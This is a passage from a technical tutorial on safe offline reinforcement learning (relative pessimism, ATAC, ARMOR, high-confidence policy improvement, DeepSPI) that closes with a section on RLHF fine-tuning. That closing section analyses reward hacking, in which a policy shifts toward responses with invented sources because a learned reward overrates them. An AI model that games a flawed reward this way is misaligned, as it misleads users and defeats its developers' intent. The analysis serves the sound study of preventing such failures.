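Let Ξ be the set of models that the data do not rule out. For Petrik and colleagues, it contains every set of transition probabilities within a stated error of the estimates, and the inequality from SPIBB's proof makes the error large enough for Ξ to contain the true process M* with probability at least 1 − δ. With π_c as the comparator, they look for the policy that solves

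max over π of min over M in Ξ of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_c, M) ].

The comparator scores zero against itself in every model, so the best policy scores at least zero. If M* is in Ξ, the true advantage of this policy cannot be smaller than its smallest advantage over the whole set, so

ρ(π, M*) − ρ(π_c, M*) ≥ 0.

The allowed loss ζ is zero, and the guarantee fails only if Ξ does not contain the true model. Neither of these depends on which policy collected the data.

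Researchers now call this approach relative pessimism. The more common absolute pessimism maximizes the smallest return, without subtracting the comparator's.

### An example with two models

Suppose the clinic has reliable data on both drugs at the first visit and on the standard drug at the second, but has never given a severe patient the alternative. Medical knowledge implies that the alternative cures either 20 or 90 percent of severe patients. The other chances of recovery are the same as before. The owners want a policy at least as good as that of a hospital that uses the alternative at both visits.

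| Drug at first and second visit | Return if 20% | Return if 90% | Smallest return | Smallest advantage over the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, standard | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.780 | −0.125 |
| Standard, alternative | 0.672 | 0.924 | 0.672 | 0.019 |
| Alternative, standard | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 | −0.180 |
| Alternative, alternative (hospital) | 0.590 | 0.905 | 0.590 | 0 |

Absolute pessimism selects the standard drug at both visits. If the alternative cures 90 percent of patients, this policy is 0.125 worse than the hospital's. Relative pessimism changes the hospital's policy only at the first visit, where it selects the standard drug because that drug is better in both models. At the second visit, where the clinic has no data, it copies the hospital. The resulting policy beats the hospital's by 0.082 or 0.019, depending on which model is correct.

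However, if the true rate is 20 percent, this policy is worth 0.672, while giving the standard drug twice is worth 0.780. The guarantee protects the owners only against doing worse than the hospital.

Petrik and colleagues give a similar example in which, depending on the model, the new policy returns 11 or −9 and the baseline returns 10 or −10. The new policy is better by 1 in both cases. A test that bounds the two policies separately would compare the new policy's worst case, −9, with the baseline's best case, 10, and reject the new policy.

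Sometimes only a randomized policy can guarantee a gain. In another example, one change to the baseline gains 1 in the first of two models and nothing in the second, and another change does the reverse. Choosing between the changes by a coin toss gains 0.5 on average in either model.

### Why the exact solution is hard to compute

Finding the worst model for a single policy is no harder than solving an ordinary Markov decision process. The algorithm can treat each state-action pair separately, picking the permitted transition probabilities that lead to the lowest future return.

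This no longer works for the difference between two policies' returns. Worse outcomes in a state that both policies visit lower both returns. Whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on how often each policy reaches that state, which depends on the transition probabilities chosen for other states.

Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of states grows. Their proof starts from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each variable to true or false. They represent each variable as a state, and the choice of that state's transition sets the variable's truth value. The advantage of one policy over the other can reach −2 only if the chosen values make the formula true. The printed proof confuses the signs of the two returns in places, but the idea is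 clear. Even without searching for a better policy, computing the smallest advantage of one given policy is NP-hard.

The problem becomes easy if the analyst knows the transition probabilities for all the comparator's actions. The comparator's return is then the same in every candidate model, so the problem reduces to ordinary worst-case optimization. The approximate algorithm of Petrik and colleagues assumes these probabilities are known.

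This shortcut can be unsafe if the comparator did not collect the data. If the clinic's estimated model happened to contain the 20 percent figure, the algorithm would treat it as exact and choose the standard drug twice. If the true rate were 90 percent, the result would be 0.125 below the hospital's.

The published tests do not include such a case. In one test, a uniformly random policy collected data on a 12 × 3 grid that represents customers of a website. The shortcut produced safe policies and did better than the other methods when data were scarce, on average over 40 runs. But a random policy tries all the baseline's actions, so the data probably covered the baseline well. Another test simulated trading electricity with a battery. The battery's physics are known and the simulated prices do not depend on who is trading, so data from any policy are equally informative about all the others.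 Only the transitions between 10 price levels were uncertain, instead of those for 1,000 state-action pairs.

### ATAC: many settings, one comparator

*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) adapted relative pessimism to neural networks. Its method, ATAC, still uses the data-collecting policy as the comparator but replaces the candidate models with candidate value functions.

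ATAC trains two kinds of network. The actor is the new policy π, and the critic f(x, a) predicts the return after action a in state x if π takes over afterwards. The actor's score is

L(π, f) = average over the logged decisions of [ f(x, π) − f(x, a) ],

where f(x, π) is the average prediction for the new policy's actions and a is the logged action. When f is the true value function of π, this score equals 1 − γ times the new policy's real advantage over the data-collecting policy. The analyst does not need to know the probabilities of the logged actions.

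Training adjusts the critic to minimize L(π, f) + βE(π, f) and the actor to maximize L(π, f). E measures how inconsistent the critic's predictions are with the logged rewards and transitions. In practice, the algorithm repeatedly draws a small batch from the log, updates two critics, and then updates the actor at a thousandth of the critics' learning rate.

With unlimited data, the resulting policy is no worse than the data-collecting policy for any β ≥ 0. The true value function has E = 0, so the critic that minimizes the sum cannot have a higher L than the true value function. The actor therefore maximizes a score that is never higher than its real advantage. An actor that copies the data-collecting policy scores zero with every critic, so the best actor scores at least zero.

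β matters more when data is limited. As an example, we can treat the 400 second-visit decisions in the clinic's original log as a separate problem. They include the decision for the one patient who recovered on the alternative drug. The exact solution of the training problem follows.

| β | Severe patients given the alternative | True loss in recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.004 |
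| 100 | 12.7% | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.299 |

At β = 0, the rewards have no influence and the actor copies the physicians. As β grows, the critic has to stay closer to the single lucky outcome, so the actor moves more patients to the worse drug.

The finite-data theorem of Cheng and colleagues limits the loss to terms of order 1/√N and β/N, where N is the number of logged decisions, plus an error from imperfect optimization. Any β much smaller than N is therefore reasonably safe in a large log. To approach the best policy that the data cover well, they recommend from their theory a β proportional to N^(2/3), which is within this range.

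The theorem assumes that the critic can represent the value function of every policy under consideration, and that the actor can represent the data-collecting policy. On the simulated hopper robot, ATAC improved on the data-collecting policy for almost all values of β except very large ones. On one dataset, it did so for values from 0.01 to 10. With a well-chosen β, it raised the score on one mixed-quality hopper dataset from 14.9 to 102.5, on a scale where random behavior scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

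ATAC did not improve on the data-collecting policy in datasets of human demonstrations for a robot hand, or in related datasets that include imitations of them. On the pen-turning task, the human data scored 207.8 and ATAC scored 53.1. None of the other methods compared succeeded either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the humans' decisions depended on memory, which the actor lacks. Memory alone does not explain the failure, because some memoryless policy performs equally well when the recorded state is complete. But the actor's network may be unable to represent that policy, or the recorded state may be incomplete.

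### ARMOR: any known comparator

ATAC averages its score over logged states, which represent the states the comparator visits only if the comparator collected the data. A different comparator may visit states that are not in the log. *ARMOR* (Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2022) therefore returns to candidate models, where it can simulate the comparator. It calls a guarantee "weak" if the comparator must be the data-collecting policy and "strong" if it can be any policy in the class under consideration.

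ARMOR uses the same max-min objective as Petrik and colleagues, but its candidate models come from a class such as neural networks. It keeps a model if the model's fit to the logged data is within a margin α of the best fit. Fit is the log-probability of the observed next states minus a penalty for errors in the predicted rewards.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the new policy is at least as good as the comparator with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee has no error term and holds for any amount of data. For a class of K models with known rewards, α = ln(K/δ) is enough, because the ratio of a wrong model's likelihood to the true model's has an expected value of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, this ratio exceeds K/δ with probability at most δ/K, so the probability that it does so for at least one of the K models is at most δ. The argument takes the logged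 states and actions as given, so it doesn't matter who chose them, provided the recorded state is complete.

In the clinic's two-model example with δ = 0.05, the margin is ln 40, or 3.69. Suppose the clinic starts giving a few severe patients the alternative drug. Each recovery favors the 90 percent model by ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50, so one recovery is not enough to exclude the 20 percent model. Three recoveries in a row exclude it, and two failures in a row exclude the 90 percent model. After two failures, ARMOR would choose the standard drug twice and gain 0.19 over the hospital.

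A larger margin delays this gain but does not affect safety. At α = 10, it takes seven recoveries or five failures to exclude a model, and until then ARMOR keeps following the hospital's policy at the second visit. A margin that is too small can do harm, so an analyst still needs a lower limit for α. At α = 1, a single failure excludes the 90 percent model. If that model is true, one clinic in ten would see treatment fail in its first patient and would then choose a policy 0.125 worse than the hospital's.

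The neural-network version works as follows.

1. Train a model of the environment on the log.
2. Draw a batch of states and actions from the log and from earlier simulations.
3. Adjust the model and two critics to make the new policy look as bad as possible next to the comparator, with penalties for a poor fit to the log and for inconsistent predictions.
4. Adjust the new policy slowly to increase its advantage.
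5. Run both policies in the model, add the states they visit to the simulations, and return to step 2.

This version replaces the margin α with two penalty weights and solves the max-min problem only approximately. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the search for an unfavorable model is too weak.

### The test on 14 datasets

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested ARMOR with a reference policy that did not collect the data. They trained the reference by imitation on expert demonstrations, then ran ARMOR on lower-quality or very different data, using two datasets for each of three walking robots and each of four robot-hand tasks. The reference often chose actions that these datasets did not contain.

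ARMOR was no worse than the reference on any of the 14 datasets and strictly better on 5. "Strictly better" means that ARMOR's confidence interval was entirely above the reference's. "No worse" means that ARMOR's average was at least as high or that the two intervals overlapped. The "no worse" result is weak evidence of safety, because more variation between training runs widens the intervals and makes the test easier to pass.

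The reference policy was close to expert level, which left little room for improvement on some tasks. Most of the learned policy's skill also came from the reference. On 12 of the datasets, the reference was strictly better than the policy ARMOR learned without it. On the hammer, door and relocation tasks, ARMOR scored between −0.1 and 6.3 without the reference.

The starting point of training also mattered. In the main test, the new policy was a learned correction added to the reference's action. When Bhardwaj and colleagues instead started from a network trained to imitate the reference on the states in the log, the new policy remained safe on the hopper, walker and hammer tasks but could perform far worse than the reference on other tasks. The theorem holds for either starting point because it assumes an exact solution.

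When the reference was a random policy, ARMOR usually improved on it across ten settings of the pessimism weight, but often still scored poorly. On one half-cheetah dataset, the reference scored −0.1, while ARMOR never scored above 1.2 and fell slightly below the reference at two settings. On the same data, ARMOR scored 45.2 when it learned a correction to a policy cloned from the log. So the choice of reference can matter far more than the pessimism weight.

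### Comparators that nothing can beat

To guarantee a gain, a new policy has to beat the comparator in every candidate model. This is impossible if the comparator is the best policy in one of them. In the two-model example, giving the standard drug twice is best at 20 percent, and switching to the alternative at the second visit is best at 90 percent. If the clinic used either as the comparator, relative pessimism could not guarantee any improvement.

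Xie and colleagues prove more generally that ARMOR cannot improve on its own output or on a policy learned by absolute pessimism. Rerunning ARMOR on the same data, with each output as the next comparator, therefore yields no further guaranteed improvement.

Regret minimization cannot be improved in this way either. It compares the new policy with the best policy for each model rather than one fixed comparator. In the example, it gives the standard drug first and then the alternative to 57 percent of severe patients, which keeps the shortfall from the best policy to 0.062 in both models. Absolute pessimism gives the alternative to none of these patients, while relative pessimism with the hospital as comparator gives it to all of them.

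Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that none of these objectives is better than the others in general, because each is optimal for the guarantee it defines. The later *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives an example where maximizing the worst-case return and minimizing the worst-case regret select different actions. With enough new experience, a learner could identify the true model and the objectives would agree, but a fixed log may not contain enough information to identify it.

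### Requirements for the comparator, model and data

Like SPIBB, ARMOR needs a reference policy that it can query in any state, including simulated states that are not in the log. If no reference policy is available, ARMOR clones one from the log. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that the guarantee then applies to the data-collecting policy, but their theorem compares the learned policy only with the clone, which may perform worse than the data-collecting policy.

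The class of models must also contain the true model. If it contains only a nearly correct one, the guarantee gains an error term, and even a small mistake can be serious when likelihood measures the fit. Suppose a model is perfect except that it gives zero probability to a rare transition. If that transition appears in the log, the model has zero likelihood and is excluded from the set. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest smoothing the likelihood to avoid this. We cannot use the log to check whether the class is adequate in states the log does not contain.

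Good coverage is unnecessary for safety but necessary for a guarantee of substantial improvement. In ARMOR's second theorem, the shortfall from any other policy π† is at most of the order

( √C(π†) + √C(π_c) ) · (V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( ln(K/δ) / n ),

where n is the number of logged transitions and C measures how poorly the data cover a policy. C is at most the largest ratio between a state-action pair's share of the policy's visits and its share of the data. If a pair makes up 10 percent of the comparator's visits but 0.1 percent of the data, this ratio is 100, and the analyst may need up to 100 times as much data for the same precision. For a pair that never occurs in the data, C can be infinite, and the theorem then promises nothing beyond the comparator's own performance. Petrik and colleagues have a similar bound, which depends on the model's errors along the paths of the optimal policy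 and the comparator.

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate safety without coverage with a row of five cells. The agent starts in the middle, and the reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. The log contains only moves to the left, but the reference policy always goes right. Ordinary offline methods learn to go left and collect 0.1. ARMOR goes right because one of the models consistent with the data has a large reward there, and only by copying the reference policy can it be sure of doing as well. If the reward at the right end were 0, ARMOR would still go there and miss the 0.1 it could have earned by following the logged moves.

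## Testing a candidate before release and repeating the cycle

The methods described so far try to make the new policy safe through how they train it. High-confidence policy improvement, by Thomas and colleagues, instead releases the finished policy only if it passes a test. The method needs no count threshold or model of the environment, but it requires the action probabilities of every policy that collected the log.

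### The release test

The user names a required performance ρ₋, usually an estimate of the current policy's, and a failure probability δ.

1. Put one fifth of the logged trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find a single candidate policy.
3. Multiply each return in the test set by its importance weight under the candidate, and compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance that holds with probability 1 − δ.
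4. Release the candidate if the bound is at least ρ₋. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and keep the current policy.

An analyst may use the test set to test only one candidate, because testing ten on the same data with δ = 0.05 could raise the chance of approving at least one bad policy to 50 percent.

Any offline algorithm, including SPIBB, can supply the candidate. Thomas and colleagues search for one that is likely to pass the test. For each policy they consider, they use the training set to predict what the lower bound will be on a test set of the given size. They choose the policy with the highest estimated performance among those likely to pass, or the one with the highest predicted bound if none is likely to pass.

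On small training sets, this search tends to find policies that look excellent and then fail the test. A second version therefore considers only mixtures απ + (1 − α)π₀ of a policy π and the initial policy π₀, and chooses α by cross-validation. With α = 0.5, an action that has probability 0.4 under π₀ can have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 under the mixture.

### Three lower bounds

Let X be a weighted return. Most values of X are small or zero, but a few can be very large, which makes their average hard to bound. For the exact bound, the method replaces every X above a cutoff c with c. If Ȳ is the average of the n resulting values and s² their variance, the bound is

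Ȳ − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The cutoff c can only lower the average, so the bound stays valid, and no single trajectory can dominate the average. The method chooses c using a separate 5% of the data. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) introduced this way to bound a policy's performance without running it.

The other two bounds are approximate. For δ = 0.05, Student's t-test subtracts about 1.65 standard errors from the average, assuming that the average is normally distributed. The bootstrap resamples the observed values with replacement 2,000 times and computes the bound from the spread of the resulting averages, after correcting for skew. It assumes that future values will be distributed like those in the log. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on either bound "semi-safe".

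To see how the three differ, suppose the candidate is the clinic's harmful policy, which gives the alternative drug to every severe patient, and the test set is the thousand patients in the original table. As before, the one lucky patient's weight of 400 raises the estimated performance to 0.96.

| Bound | Extra assumption | Result for the clinic's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality, c = 1 | None | 0.55 |
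| t-test | The average is normally distributed | 0.37 |
| Bootstrap | The log shows the full range of outcomes | just under 0.60 |

All three bounds are far below the current policy's 0.780, so the clinic would reject the candidate. Without the lucky patient, the t-test's bound would have been higher, at 0.57, because a single huge value raises the standard error more than it raises the average.

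Thomas and colleagues compared the error rates of 95% bounds on a skewed distribution that resembles weighted returns, using 100,000 trials and samples of 20 to 2,000 values. The exact bound was never wrong, which means it was much lower than necessary. The t-test's error rate was low on small samples and approached the permitted 5% on large ones, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. Neither approximate bound is guaranteed to keep its error rate this low on another distribution.

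In tests on Mountain Car, a standard control task, an improved policy passed the exact bound with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when cross-validation limited the candidate. The bootstrap needed the least data. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions went straight to an optimal policy.

The scale of the returns also matters. The method rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, so missing a rare, heavily weighted trajectory makes the estimate too low. If the clinic instead scored a recovery as 0 and a failure as −1, every weighted return for the harmful policy would be zero in the 37 percent of logs where no severe patient received the alternative drug. The t-test would then assign that policy the highest possible return, with no uncertainty.

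### Long trajectories

If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each logged action, a trajectory's weight is 2 after one step, 1,024 after ten and more than a million after twenty.

Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions at random for ten steps, and the new one always takes the first, which earns 0.1 each time. Only one logged trajectory in 1,024 matches the new policy at every step, and every other trajectory has a weight of zero. The weighted return has a variance of 1,023. To reduce the t-test's margin to 0.1, the analyst would need about 277,000 trajectories.

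*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) mostly uses per-step weights, which multiply each reward only by the probability ratios up to that step. A trajectory that matches the new policy only at first therefore still contributes its early rewards. In the example, this reduces the variance to 60 and the number of trajectories required to about 16,000. Per-step weights would make no difference if the only reward came at the end.

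Keeping the new policy close to the old one helps more. With α = 0.1, the new policy takes the first action 55 percent of the time, and no ten-step weight can exceed 2.6. But the policy then gains only a tenth of the possible improvement.

The method suits advertising because most trajectories there are short. Theocharous and colleagues evaluated policies for a bank's website using data from visitors who had been shown one of seven offers at random. Their new policies chose the preferred offer 90 percent of the time, compared with one time in seven under the random policy, so a visit in which that offer was shown has a ratio of 6.3. Multiplying the ratios over three such visits would give a weight of about 250, but only about 5 percent of visits were repeat visits.

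### Logs from several policies

Data from several known policies can easily be combined if each trajectory is labeled with the policy that generated it. The analyst weights each return by the probability of the trajectory's actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the source policy. The weighted returns from all sources then estimate the new policy's performance. But if a source policy never takes some of the new policy's actions, its trajectories make the estimate too low, so the lower bound remains valid but may be too low to be useful.

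Dividing by the mixture's probability reduces this problem. The mixture's probability for a trajectory is the average probability of its actions across the sources, weighted by the number of trajectories from each. Suppose two sources contributed equally, one takes an action 1 percent of the time and the other 99 percent, and the new policy always takes it. The separate weights are 100 and 1.01, while the mixture gives a weight of 2 to both. The published bounds assume that all the weighted returns have the same expected value. With mixture weights, this holds if the source of each trajectory was chosen at random, but not if the number of trajectories from each source was fixed in advance.

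If the sources are unlabeled, an analyst might divide by the pooled policy's probabilities instead. In the earlier task with two decisions, half the logged trajectories are left-left, so the probability of left-left under the mixture is 1/2. The pooled policy chooses left half the time at each step, so its probability of left-left is 1/4, which doubles the weight. The table shows the estimated performance of four policies when the log contains exactly the expected outcomes. The clinic is the one with two groups of physicians.

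| Policy to evaluate | True performance | Own policy's probability | Mixture's probability | Pooled policy's probability | Occupancy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task: left, left | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Task: left, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinic: alternative, standard | 0.725 | 0.363 | 0.725 | 0.905 | 0.725 |
| Clinic: standard, standard | 0.780 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.780 |

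With the pooled policy, the estimate for left-left is 2, although no return can exceed 1. The error is harder to notice in the clinic example. With 1,000 patients, the t-test's lower bound for the alternative drug followed by the standard drug is 0.84. The test would approve this policy even if the owners required at least 0.80, and a larger log would make this mistake more likely.

Occupancy weights, in the last column, avoid multiplying probabilities over a whole trajectory. They multiply each reward by

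(new policy's discounted visits to the state-action pair) / (the log's discounted visits to the pair per trajectory).

For the standard drug at both visits, the weight is 2 for mild patients on that drug and 0.36/0.225 = 1.6 for severe ones. This gives the correct estimate, 0.6 + 0.18 = 0.78. The analyst does not need to know which policy produced which trajectory, and the weights do not grow exponentially with the number of steps. The weights also let the analyst combine first visits from one group with second visits from the other, which trajectory weights don't allow.

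However, the analyst has to estimate the new policy's visits, for example with the estimated model. An error in that estimate affects many weighted rewards at once, so the three lower bounds no longer apply as they stand. Occupancy weights also require a complete state. In the two-decision task, they give left-right a value of 1 instead of 0, as the estimated model does. Trajectory weights don't require the recorded state to be complete, so they give this policy the correct value as long as the logging policies' decisions depended only on recorded information.

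Adding all earlier actions and observations to the state also corrects the pooled policy's probabilities. The probability of left-left is then 1/2 × 1, the same as under the mixture. In long trajectories, though, almost every such history occurs only once, so the counts become useless.

### Repeated releases

An organisation that releases a new policy usually logs the policy's decisions and later uses them to train the next one. Each log therefore comes from a different policy, which is known if the organisation stores the probability of the chosen action with every decision. SPIBB's assumption of a single known baseline holds in each round if the analyst uses only the latest log and improves on the policy that produced it.

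In the earlier four-action example, Π_b-SPIBB reduced the probability of one well-observed action to zero. The next log will contain no examples of that action, so an analyst who has discarded the older logs can never reconsider it.

The larger problem is that the baseline changes each round. With an allowed loss of ζ = 0.02 per round, each policy may be 0.02 worse than the last, so ten rounds allow performance to fall by 0.2, from 0.780 to 0.580. The clinic's worst possible policy has a performance of 0.590, so the ten guarantees together don't rule out any policy.

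By the union bound, ten rounds with δ = 0.05 have a probability of up to 0.5 that at least one guarantee fails. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound that Thomas and colleagues originally gave for any number of rounds k, from min{1, 2δ} to min{1, kδ}. Independent rounds would give 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, but the rounds share training data, and Thomas notes that nobody has shown whether this lower figure holds. Rounds in which the candidate fails the test also count, so a team that tests a candidate every month and releases one only in the tenth has had ten chances to approve a bad policy.

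To keep the total failure probability at 0.05 over ten rounds, the analyst can use δ = 0.005 in each. This tenfold reduction raises ln(2/δ) in the bound's main term from 3.7 to 6.0, which requires only about 62 percent more data. If the number of rounds is unknown, using δ/(k(k + 1)) in round k keeps the total below δ however many rounds are run.

Reducing ζ tenfold would take about a hundred times as much data. Testing every candidate against the original policy avoids the need for this extra data. If each candidate has to come within 0.02 of that policy, the loss relative to it stays within 0.02 however many releases follow. But this test alone would let a clinic that had improved to 0.90 fall back to 0.76. An organisation can therefore test candidates against both the original policy and the current one. The first test limits the total loss, and the second makes a large drop from the current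 policy less likely.

Daedalus, the repeated version of the method, uses a fixed requirement. It collects new trajectories with the best policy approved so far, adds a fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set, and tests a new candidate. After approving a policy, it empties the test set, because the old test data influenced which policy collects the next trajectories and therefore influences the next candidate.

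Thomas and colleagues nevertheless recommend a variant, Daedalus2, which keeps the old test data. They expect the resulting bias to be small compared with how conservative the exact bound is. The proof for Daedalus2 holds only until the policy first changes. In the experiments, Daedalus2 wrongly approved policies in less than 0.6 percent of cases on Mountain Car and never on a small grid or in simulated advertising. With 200 Mountain Car trajectories and the approximate bounds, it reached an average performance of 0.7 to 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for a single round on the same amount of data. Better policies collect data more relevant to still better ones, so the importance weights stay smaller.

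Candidates should be compared with a fixed policy rather than an old performance figure, because the environment may change between releases. Theocharous and colleagues estimated one advertising policy's click rate over about 300,000 visits to a hotel and entertainment company's website, and found that it fell from 10 percent to nearly zero before recovering. Using the first day's rate as the baseline would have made later candidates look bad, while using the lowest rate would have let almost any candidate pass. If the original policy keeps serving a small random share of users, the organisation can compare it with the candidate under the same conditions.

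Another option is to forecast the policy's next performance with a time-series model. On the hotel data, this reduced the typical error from 0.036 to 0.025 compared with averaging all past estimates. On a bank's data, which changed little over time, the two methods did equally well. The forecasts come without a guarantee, and Theocharous and colleagues consider a high-confidence forecast infeasible without assumptions about how the environment changes.

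Once a policy is running, the organisation can measure its performance directly from the logged returns, as it did for the baseline. This can't prevent the release of a bad policy, but it can limit how long that policy stays in use and keep it from becoming the next baseline.

### Fresh data for every update

DeepSPI, a 2025 algorithm by Delgrange and colleagues, does not use a fixed log. It collects new data with the current policy before every update and discards the data afterward, so the baseline is always the policy that produced the data. However, each new policy acts in the real environment before anyone has tested it, which is harmless in a video game but can be dangerous in a clinic.

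The algorithm trains a neural network that compresses each observation, a model that predicts rewards and next states in the compressed form, and a policy. Delgrange and colleagues prove that if the new policy looks better than the current one in the model, it is also better in the real environment, up to a loss of

ζ = H (L_R/γ + K L_P) · [ 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) ].

H is the average episode length, and L_R and L_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states on the current policy's data. K limits how sharply values can differ between similar states. D is the largest ratio between the new and old probabilities of any action. The formula has no minimum count for every state-action pair, because errors matter only in proportion to how often the current policy encounters them.

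The formula requires D to be below 1/γ. Probability ratios compound over the steps of a trajectory, as they do in importance weights, so the discount factor has to shrink the later terms faster than the ratios can increase them. With γ = 0.99, a single update may raise an action's probability by only about 1 percent of its current value. Raising that probability from 1 percent to 50 percent would take about 390 updates.

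The required sample sizes are again impractically large. Delgrange and colleagues also give a version for errors estimated from data, which applies to models with finitely many compressed states. The condition printed in that theorem has a factor inside the logarithm that is outside it in the proof. With rewards of at most 1 and episodes of up to 100 steps, returns can be as large as 100. For D = 1.005 and δ = 0.05, the proof's condition then requires about 5 × 10¹⁴ transitions to estimate ζ to within 1.

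DeepSPI builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which removes the incentive to move the ratio of new to old action probabilities outside a chosen range. Before applying this limit, DeepSPI subtracts the model's prediction errors from each action's estimated advantage. This discourages changes to the compressed representation that would push the policy too far from the current one.

A small maze shows why the representation matters. At the end of one corridor, moving up gives a large reward, and at the end of another, it gives a large penalty. In the median of ten runs, PPO's network represented the two end cells identically, so its policy avoided moving up in either and earned about 4.8. DeepSPI represented them differently and earned about 8. These runs used a limit on the ratios that matches the theory.

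The main test used Atari games, made less predictable by repeating the previous action 30 percent of the time and starting each game after a random delay. Over eight runs per game, DeepSPI scored better overall than both PPO and a version of PPO with the same prediction losses simply added. It beat PPO in 41 of 61 environments, although the paper elsewhere gives the size of the benchmark as 57. Training took 62 minutes per run instead of 17. DeepSPI also predicted the next state significantly more accurately than the version with added losses, but its reward predictions were not significantly more accurate.

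The theorem doesn't cover these Atari results. The runs used γ = 0.99, and their PPO-style training encouraged ratios between 0.9 and 1.1 but didn't enforce that range. Even a ratio of 1.1 violates the condition D < 1/γ. The theorem also describes a policy that improves inside the learned model, whereas DeepSPI updates its policy on real experience. Delgrange and colleagues tested a variant that trains the policy only on the model's simulated trajectories. It made progress in several games, but its median score across the benchmark was lower than PPO's.

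Fresh data also do not prevent losses from accumulating, because each update makes the latest policy the new baseline. A user who needs assurance about the final result can run both the finished policy and the original one in the simulator and compare their average returns.

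## What carries over to fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning a language model on human preferences is a one-step version of the clinic's problem. The prompt x is the state, the whole response y is the action, and the baseline is the reference model π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these probabilities gives π_ref(y | x) exactly for any response, so the assumption that the analyst knows the baseline holds.

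In fine-tuning, the log is a preference dataset, in which each entry contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the one that an annotator preferred. The reference model often did not write both responses, although theoretical work commonly assumes that it did. Developers also reuse public collections such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many other models.

The log also contains comparisons instead of rewards. Most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers response y to response y′ for prompt x with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Fitting this formula to the labels gives a learned reward r̂. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the labels cannot determine the absolute level of the reward for a prompt.

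### Staying close to the reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ].

Both averages are over the new policy's responses. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalizes distance from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For each prompt, the solution is

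π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r̂(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The penalty limits the change but does not depend on how reliable the learned reward is. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reward model greatly overrates the rarest one, which cites an invented source.

| Response | Intended reward | Learned reward | Reference | New policy, β = 2 | New policy, β = 1 |
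|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | 1 | 50% | 52% | 37% |
| Vague | 0.5 | 0.5 | 49% | 40% | 22% |
| Invented source | 0 | 5 | 1% | 8% | 41% |
| Average intended reward | | | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.483 |

At β = 2, the KL divergence is only 0.10, yet the policy is worse than the reference. The best choice, β near 6, gains less than 0.003. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out that a bounded divergence still allows exponentially large probability ratios. For example, a policy can raise a response's probability from one in ten billion to 5 percent with a divergence below 1.

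The false reward of 5 could have two causes. The dataset may contain only a few responses with invented sources, which annotators happened to like, as with the clinic's lucky patient, and more comparisons would correct the error. Or annotators may consistently prefer such responses because they look well researched. More comparisons would then reinforce the error, because the learned reward correctly predicts the annotators' choices, which differ from what the developer intended.

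Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how often fine-tuning makes a model worse than its reference. They fine-tuned two models using rewards from 20 separately trained reward models, and judged the results with another reward model not used in training. With the standard method, the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell below its reference with probability 0.28 under the tightest limit on divergence and 0.64 under the loosest. Dividing each response's centered reward by its variance across the 20 models reduced these probabilities to 0.07 and 0.05. The correction helped the smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, less, and made almost no difference under tight limits. It depends on disagreement between the reward models, so it cannot detect an error that they all learned from the same annotators.

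A different penalty can protect the intended reward under a stronger assumption. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking as optimizing a learned or hand-written reward until the true reward falls below the base policy's. They assume that the two rewards have a positive correlation r on the base policy's own behavior. In the table, r is 0.24. Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence χ², which for a single prompt is the quantity D from conservative Q-learning. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under the reference model,

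gain in intended reward ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in learned reward − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ].

The learned reward is the sum of a part proportional to the intended reward and an uncorrelated remainder. Changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ² times the remainder's standard deviation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the matching penalty strength as the learned reward's standard deviation times √(1 − r²).

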